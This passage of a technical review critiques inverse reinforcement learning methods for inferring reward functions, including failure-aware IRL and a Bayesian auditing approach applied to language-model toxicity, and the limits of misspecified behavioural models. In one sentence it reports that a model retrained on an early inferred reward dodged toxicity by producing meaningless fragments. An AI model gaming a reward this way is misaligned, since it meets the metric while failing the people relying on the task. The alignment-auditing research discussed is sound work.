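Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the inferred reward function after each of 60 rounds of training the 70-million-parameter version. Eight of the 60 functions classified text about equally well but assigned rewards of different sizes. Some mainly gave high rewards to harmless text, others low rewards to toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it may reflect different human preferences, but the true reward here came from one classifier, so there were no different preferences to reflect. Adding a constant to every reward is enough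 to turn "rewards harmless text" into "punishes toxic text", as with the agent that might like B or dislike A.

### Failure-aware IRL

Patel, Bou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, wanted to reduce this ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel and colleagues argue that standard methods spend too much effort on easy pairs. Their failure-aware IRL concentrates on pairs that the current reward estimate gets wrong or barely gets right, which they call failures. They identify these in two ways:

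- **By margin:** a pair is a failure if its score difference Δ is below a threshold, which changes during training so that the method corrects clear errors first and then subtler ones.
- **By label:** if someone has labelled the texts as toxic or non-toxic, a pair is also a failure when either text's reward has the wrong sign.

The reward is the sum of two parts, one trained on all pairs and the other only on failures, under stricter conditions. In the maximum-margin version, failures must meet a larger margin, M_fail instead of M. In the maximum-entropy version, failures either count more in the loss or have a lower temperature, which makes the loss more sensitive to the score difference.

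Patel and colleagues prove that these changes shrink the feasible set. Any reward that separates the failures by the margin M_fail also separates them by M, so every reward that meets the new margin conditions also meets the old ones. For the loss, they argue that the failure-aware version is never lower than the ordinary one, so fewer rewards stay below a given threshold η. They conclude in a corollary that the set's diameter, volume and directional width all strictly fall. A smaller set does not guarantee this, as in the example of the square with its corner cut off, and the argument has other problems too.

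### What a larger margin rules out

Raising the margin on failures can only rule out weight vectors that are too short. If a weight vector θ met the old margin M on every pair, multiplying it by M_fail/M is enough to meet the new margin M_fail, and this doesn't change the trade-offs between features.

For example, the dispatcher's weights (29, −10) only just met a margin of 1 on the second comparison. If that comparison counts as a failure and needs a margin of 2, these weights no longer fit. Doubling them to (58, −20) meets the new margin, but a parcel is still worth 2.9 litres.

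The diameter, volume and directional width also stay infinite, as with any fixed margin. If θ fits, the weights 2θ exceed every margin, so a ball of some radius r around 2θ also fits. Multiplying every point in that ball by any c above 1 gives a ball of radius cr that fits too, so the set contains balls of every size. The same argument applies with the larger margin, and to the scores of a neural network whose last layer is linear, since scaling that layer scales every reward.

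Raising a margin may not remove even short vectors from the set. Suppose a second of the dispatcher's comparisons has a feature difference of (4, 2), twice that of the first. A margin of 1 on the first comparison already guarantees a margin of 2 on the second, so raising the second's required margin from 1 to 2 excludes nothing. The second comparison could still count as a failure early in training, when all scores are near zero. The theorem's claim of a strictly smaller set therefore holds only if the new constraint excludes a vector that the others allow.

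When the length of the weights is limited, a larger margin can narrow the range of possible rewards. With weights of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.5 on both of the dispatcher's original comparisons, a parcel is worth between 0.82 and 1.92 litres. Raising the margin on the second comparison to 1 narrows the range to between 0.82 and 1.33. If the dispatcher really values a parcel at 1.8 litres, the weights of length 1 are (0.87, −0.49), and they separate the second pair by only 0.58, so the larger margin excludes the true reward.

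The second pair is hard in this example because the dispatcher finds the two options almost equally good. The same can happen when two models write harmless completions and the toxicity classifier gives them nearly equal scores. A larger margin then forces the inferred reward to exaggerate a small difference. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake real ambiguity in a preference for an error.

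One of their experiments fits this explanation. They kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share in which a toxic completion became a non-toxic one. When this share was low and most pairs compared two harmless texts, failure-aware IRL did no better than the standard methods, or slightly worse. As the share rose, it improved faster than the standard methods did.

### What a reweighted loss rules out

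Counting failures more than once raises the loss, so the theorem's inclusion holds for a fixed threshold. But the same reasoning would also show that doubling the whole loss reduces ambiguity, even though doubling teaches the observer nothing. If L(θ) is the original loss, the weights with 2L(θ) ≤ η are those with L(θ) ≤ η/2, a smaller set that the observer could have obtained by choosing the lower threshold from the start.

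Doubling the weight of only the failures, meaning the answers that go against the majority, also changes which reward fits best. The dispatcher judged each pair of routes ten times, with one failure on the first pair and two on the second. With every answer counted once, the best-fitting weights valued a parcel at 1.6 litres. Counting the three failures twice changes the best-fitting score differences to log(9/2) = 1.50 and log(8/4) = 0.69, which give weights of about (1.04, −0.58), or 1.8 litres per parcel.

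The lowest possible loss also rises, from 8.3 to 12.9. At the earlier threshold of η = 10, some rewards fit before the change and none fit after it. The set of fitting rewards is smaller only because it is empty, which is not a good reason to conclude that the observer has nearly identified the reward.

Lowering the temperature τ raises the loss for a single pair, log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), only if the pair is in the wrong order. The proof has a more basic problem because it assumes the loss rises for every pair.

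| Score difference Δ | Loss with τ = 1 | Loss with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.127 |

Some failures are pairs ranked correctly by a small margin, and a lower temperature reduces the loss on them. With one pair and a threshold of η = 0.2, the ordinary loss requires a score difference of at least 1.51, but the version with τ = 0.5 requires only 0.75, so its feasible set is larger.

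The inclusion is reversed whenever η is below log 2. Every reward in the ordinary set then ranks every pair correctly. Lowering the temperature reduces the loss on correctly ranked pairs, so all these rewards also belong to the new set.

### What survives of the argument

The inclusion does hold for larger margins and for extra weight at a fixed threshold. Patel and colleagues are also right that hard pairs can be informative. In the dispatcher's wedge, one of the comparisons becomes a tie at each limit, 0.5 and 3 litres, while a comparison that every fitting reward decides by a wide margin does not narrow the wedge. This is a good reason to collect new comparisons near a tie. It does not apply to giving an old comparison more weight, because the dispatcher's answer already supplied its inequality.

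By contrast, each new constraint in Kim and colleagues' method comes from another demonstrator's behaviour. They assume that the declared limits are true. Failure-aware IRL would similarly need to assume that the true reward meets its margins within the observer's limit on the weights.

The theorem also applies to a fixed list of failures, while the algorithm keeps updating its list. The extra weight on failures starts at 10 and decays during training, and in the version that identifies failures by margin, the share of pairs counted as failures falls from 20 per cent to zero. By the end, the algorithm is minimising almost the ordinary loss again. Any lasting benefit must then come from which of the ordinary loss's solutions training reaches, which the theorem does not cover because it is about the size of the solution set.

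### The experiments

The method could still find better rewards in practice, regardless of how it affects the feasible set. Patel and colleagues tested it on four models with between 135 million and 410 million parameters, which is very small for language models. They first used RLHF with a toxicity classifier to make each model less toxic, then generated 20,000 pairs of completions per model from prompts likely to provoke toxic text. The reward was a two-layer neural network on top of a fixed representation of the text, rather than the linear reward in the theorem.

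The table gives their main results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 combines precision and recall in classifying text, and AUC is the chance that a random non-toxic text scores above a random toxic one. Higher is better for both. The last column is a STARC-style distance from the true reward, so lower is better.

| Method | How it identifies failures | F1 | AUC | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
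| Maximum margin | Not used | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | Not used | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin | Toxicity labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy | Toxicity labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin | Small margins | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
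| Failure-aware maximum entropy | Small margins | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

In the current version of Patel and colleagues' paper, the text contradicts the table on the self-supervised version, which identifies failures by margin and needs no labels. In the table, the two self-supervised rewards are the farthest from the true one, at 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the standard methods. Patel and colleagues write that the self-supervised version has the lowest distance and reduces it by up to 24 per cent, but the change from 0.686 to 0.850 is a 24 per cent increase.

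The versions with toxicity labels did reduce the distance, by 2 per cent for maximum margin and 11 per cent for maximum entropy. But the standard methods did not receive these labels, which indicate whether each text should have a positive or negative reward. Comparisons alone cannot provide that information. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the focus on failures.

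The self-supervised maximum-entropy version was nevertheless the best classifier. It classified 82.5 per cent of 10,000 online comments correctly, compared with 77.0 per cent for ordinary maximum entropy. A reward can classify better and still be farther from the true reward, because classification depends only on which side of a cut-off a text's score falls, while the distance also depends on how far apart the scores are. A method that pushes apart the scores in borderline pairs might well improve classification but increase the distance from the true reward.

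To measure the distance between two reward functions, Patel and colleagues subtract each function's average reward over all texts, divide by the sum of the absolute values, and add up the remaining differences. The original STARC distances would subtract a separate average for each prompt, because adding the same bonus to all of a prompt's completions doesn't affect the choice among them. An appendix to the paper defines STARC differently, as the squared error left after the best rescaling and shift.

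The most practical test used the inferred rewards to retrain a 360-million-parameter model. About 6 per cent of its completions were toxic with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent with a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent with the true reward. This is the best evidence that the method is useful, though it comes from one model and one kind of behaviour. The failure-aware reward could have worked better in training even if the feasible set was as large as before, so the result doesn't show that the inferred reward is less ambiguous.

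### What variance across random seeds can show

Patel and colleagues also report that their rewards vary less when they repeat the training with different random seeds, and infer from this that the feasible set is smaller. But in their table, the ± figures for the distance are larger for all four failure-aware methods than for either standard method. The pattern is mixed for F1 and AUC.

Even a clear fall in this variance would be weak evidence about the size of the set. Repeating the training measures how much the algorithm's choice varies, and an algorithm with a strict rule for choosing will always make the same choice. For example, if an observer always chooses the dispatcher's shortest weights with a margin of 1, every seed gives 1.33 litres per parcel, even though every value between 0.5 and 3 still fits.

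High variance across seeds is more informative than low variance. If several seeds produce different rewards that all fit the data, those rewards belong to the feasible set, and the largest distance between them is a lower bound on its diameter. The observer should first remove differences in scale and shift, because otherwise the distance may mostly reflect when each run stopped. To measure the set's full size, the observer has to search for its extremes, for instance by computing the directional width for a pair of texts.

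### Reporting a distribution over rewards

Bayesian methods report a whole distribution instead of one reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, start from a prior in which every weight is normally distributed around zero, and use the maximum-entropy model of comparisons to update it. The result is a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each reward is given the data. They approximate it with a normal distribution in which the weights are independent, and measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix:

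log det Σ = log σ₁² + log σ₂² + … + log σ_d²,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of weight i. As in preference elicitation, this is a measure of volume, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant.

In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant of the posterior covariance was −196 after one round of inference. When Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next, it fell to −897, which means the posterior's volume was smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁵². But that reduction is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each feature the model uses to represent text, so the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from 0.95 to 0.80. Accuracy on pairs was about the same, at 76.0 per cent with one round and 75.2 per cent with five.

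The number of features also matters when comparing models. Bou and colleagues take the 8-billion-parameter model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign that its reward is better identified than the smaller model's. But the larger model has 4,096 features, so its typical standard deviation is 0.85, slightly larger than the smaller model's.

It is also unclear why five rounds would do better than one. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the observer processes the data all at once or in parts. If both runs used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or from how well the algorithm optimised it. If the single round used fewer pairs, the comparison mainly measures the effect of more data.

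Bou and colleagues interpret a steady fall in the log-determinant as evidence that ambiguity is shrinking, and a rise as a warning of conflicting data. With their approximation, however, a rise is impossible if the optimisation succeeds. The best-fitting variance for weight i satisfies

1/σ_i² (new) = 1/σ_i² (old) + Σ E[α²P(1 − P)x_i²],

where the sum runs over the pairs in the new round, x_i is the difference in feature i, P is the predicted probability of the observed choice, α is a fixed scale and E averages over the new posterior. No term in the sum can be negative, so the variance can never increase. Random answers would make the posterior contract too.

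Treating the weights as independent can also hide the ambiguity the observer wants to measure. Suppose two weights have prior standard deviations of 1, and the data determine only their sum, to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The data give no information about the difference between the weights, so each has a true posterior standard deviation of about 0.71. The independence approximation gives 0.10 for each, because it holds one weight fixed while the other varies, but in the true posterior one can rise as the other falls. Features in language models often overlap, so this is a realistic concern.

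Bou and colleagues also retrained a model on the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. With later rounds' rewards, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The later rewards drew on more data, so the experiment shows that more comparisons helped. It does not test the posterior's spread, because the training used only the average.

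Bou and colleagues found the spread more useful when they examined it for each text separately. The variance of a text's reward is the sum of σ_i²φ_i² over its features, a Bayesian counterpart of directional width. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether this variance could identify the affected completions. The variance ranked an affected completion above an unaffected one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for the toxicity classifier's score. An auditor could use the variance to decide which texts people should compare next. However, the formula gives a high variance to any text with unusually large features, even if all plausible rewards agree on how it ranks against other texts.

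## Can the set of fitting rewards be small and still miss the true reward?

The diameter or volume of the feasible set, or the posterior variance, measures uncertainty only under an assumed behavioural model. If the observer assumes a model f but the agent follows a different model g, the observer sees the behaviour g(R*) and searches for rewards R with f(R) = g(R*). The true reward R* may not be among them, however small the feasible set is.

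### A perfect fit with the wrong discount factor

Suppose a worker can turn down a task, for a reward of 0, or accept it. Accepting requires effort now, for a reward of −c, and brings a payment worth 10 one step later. If c is 4 and the worker's discount factor is 0.5, accepting is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, so a noisy worker with α = 1 accepts 73 per cent of the time.

An observer knows everything except c and the discount factor, and assumes the discount factor is 0.9. The 73 per cent then implies that accepting is worth 1, so −c + 9 = 1 and c = 8. Only this value fits, so the diameter of the feasible set is zero, and the model reproduces the worker's behaviour exactly. More observations of the same choice would only make the observer more confident that c = 8.

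The mistake shows up when payment is immediate. If someone offers 6, the worker gains 2 by accepting and does so 88 per cent of the time, but the observer expects the worker to lose 2 by accepting and to do so 12 per cent of the time.

A perfect fit is generally weak evidence for a softmax model. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward log π(a | s) always fits the observed choices perfectly, although it usually differs from the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may differ from the agent's.

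### Which errors a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out which agents can differ from each standard model without harming the inferred reward. The table omits agents that fit the assumed model.

| Assumed model | The observer still finds the best policies for | The observer still ranks all policies correctly for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | No other agents | No other agents |
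| Boltzmann-rational | Agents that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational agents with another temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | A class with no simple description | Maximum-causal-entropy agents with another temperature |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust because the observer only has to identify the most frequent action. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and an agent picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Using the Boltzmann model, an observer correctly concludes that the first option is best but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good, which matters when the first option is unavailable.

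Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no test with STARC distance. For either softmax model f, they prove that the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some transformation that moves each reward by at most ε. In words, the agent must act just as the model predicts for some reward close to its own. Villin and colleagues make a similar assumption about experts who are slightly mistaken about their goal, and find that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual sampling error.

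Many small errors do not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, and the agent's actions can affect where it goes, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, which is typical of two unrelated rewards. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state.

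For example, shaping that adds a reward of 900 for entering a state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it at the next step does not change behavior at a discount factor of 0.9, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.89 acts as if entering the state carried a bonus of 10. An observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that the bonus is real. Scaling up the reward and penalty together would produce a larger bonus, however close the two discount factors are.

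Errors in the transition probabilities do harm for the reason shown in the ferry example, where rewards with the same average under one set of probabilities favoured different choices under another.

Slight errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. A noisy agent with r_B − r_A = 0.02 picks B 50.5 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite reward picks it 49.5 per cent. Their policies are almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. Requiring all rewards to have the same length does not help, because shaping can account for almost all of a reward's length without affecting behaviour.

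These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including ones with huge payments that nearly cancel. In the worker example, the observer knows that the payment is worth 10, so using a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 changes the inferred cost only from 4 to 4.1. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove the counterexamples, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

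### Agents that change their minds

The standard models all assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weights such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0.

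Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What a person does depends on how they handle this reversal:

- A resolute person buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve person buys it and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys it.

Suppose an observer who assumes exponential discounting watches the naïve person. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and not using it can be optimal only if buying is worth at least 0. The feasible set therefore excludes the true value of −1, and the observer concludes that the person doesn't mind buying a membership they won't use.

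Even with the correct model, behavior doesn't uniquely determine the reward. Adding 15 to the reward for buying and subtracting 30 from the rewards for both exercising and going home afterwards leaves all three people's behavior unchanged. At the first step, a hyperbolic discounter halves the later loss of 30, so it cancels the 15 added to buying. At the second step, exercising and going home both lose 30, so the choice between them stays the same.

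But suppose someone uses the reward to plan for the person with a constant discount factor of 0.9. Buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original reward but −3.1 under the altered one, where going home at the start is better. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in nearly every environment with a fixed maximum length, unless the planner's discount factor equals the ratio of the person's first two weights, which is 0.5 here. They leave open how large the errors can be when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

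### If the planner is unknown too

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why an observer cannot rule out a wrong model by learning it from the same behaviour as the reward. The paper uses "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy, which includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy must split it into a planner and a reward, and there are at least three ways to do this for an agent that always goes to B.

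| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for going to B, 0 for going to A | Rational, and likes B |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going to B, 0 for going to A | Always does what it likes least |
| Goes to B whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no preferences |

Every reward fits, because a planner can ignore its reward. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the planner can ignore its reward there too. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a helper chooses for the agent, the helper's loss under some fitting reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

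Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward, turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table takes only a few instructions to build from the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length.

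Besides the policy, a realistic account of a person has to include which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic pair more complex than the degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

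They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the program's length, so the true pair and the reversed pair are about equally simple. A small difference in length could still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If the reversed pair were ten bits longer, it would be about a thousand times less likely. But they don't show that the reversed pair is longer.

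The result also depends on the programming language, because the true pair could have the shortest code in a contrived language. Other measures of simplicity are not clearly better. Counting running time still allows degenerate pairs. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the agent with no preferences, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the other two rows of the table.

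### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

Psychology is one source of behavioural models. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested models of many human biases and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people plan over the full horizon. Its method trains several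 policies with the same reward but different planning horizons, and mixes them according to the situation.

They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7 per cent of actions correctly for crossing and 71.8 per cent for driving, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for standard adversarial IRL. However, the reward it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the gain seems to come from a better account of how people plan and does not show that the method recovered what they wanted.

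An observer can also learn a person's planner from their behaviour in tasks where their reward is known, then use that planner to infer the reward in tasks where it is unknown. In the worker example, offering payment on the spot would reveal the cost of 4, and the choice with delayed payment would then reveal the discount factor of 0.5. This works only if the person plans the same way in both kinds of task. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they learned the planner and the reward in separate steps.

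Rawat and Rust describe a case where researchers can use a known reward to infer an agent's beliefs. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers could treat the reward as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, they could then infer how the player thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning.

Partial knowledge of the planner may be enough. The Boltzmann result above requires only that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This rules out an agent that always does what it likes least, and the observer doesn't need to know the exact form of the noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also assumes less than noisy optimality, and infers the reward of an agent whose policy is still changing as it learns.

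Knowledge of the agent's internal workings could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, from her cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is even better. These two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when those chances are good, she wants the money. But the observer must know what the quantities in that procedure stand for to conclude this, and that is hard to work out when the procedure is in a human brain.

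### A wide set or a strong assumption

Econometricians have long faced the same choice. Under what the economist Charles Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer a survey, and 60 per cent of those who answer say yes. Without assumptions about the others, the share of the whole group who would say yes is between 48 and 68 per cent. Assuming that the others would say yes at the same rate gives exactly 60 per cent, but the survey contains no evidence for that assumption.

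Elie Tamer, another econometrician, argues that a model can be informative about a quantity without determining it exactly. Researchers can start from weak assumptions and gradually add stronger ones, so that readers see what each one contributes. For the worker who accepts 73 per cent of the time, the cost of effort is c = 10γ − 1, which gives the following ranges.

| Assumed discount factor | Cost of effort | Likely to accept 6 on the spot? | Likely to accept 10 on the spot? |
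|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.9 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 7 to 8.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 4 to 8.5 | Unclear | Yes |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 9 | Unclear | Yes |

The first two rows give a definite but wrong answer about the offer of 6. The second row also shows that reporting a range doesn't prevent this error if the range is too narrow. The last row is almost useless for estimating the cost, but it still determines the answer for the offer of 10.

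The same trade-off applies to the declared limits of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues and to required margins. A higher limit or a smaller margin makes the set of fitting rewards larger but also more likely to contain the true reward.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an agent's beliefs about its environment. It examines which actions the agent might still take in a new situation, rather than describing every set of beliefs that fits the agent's behaviour.
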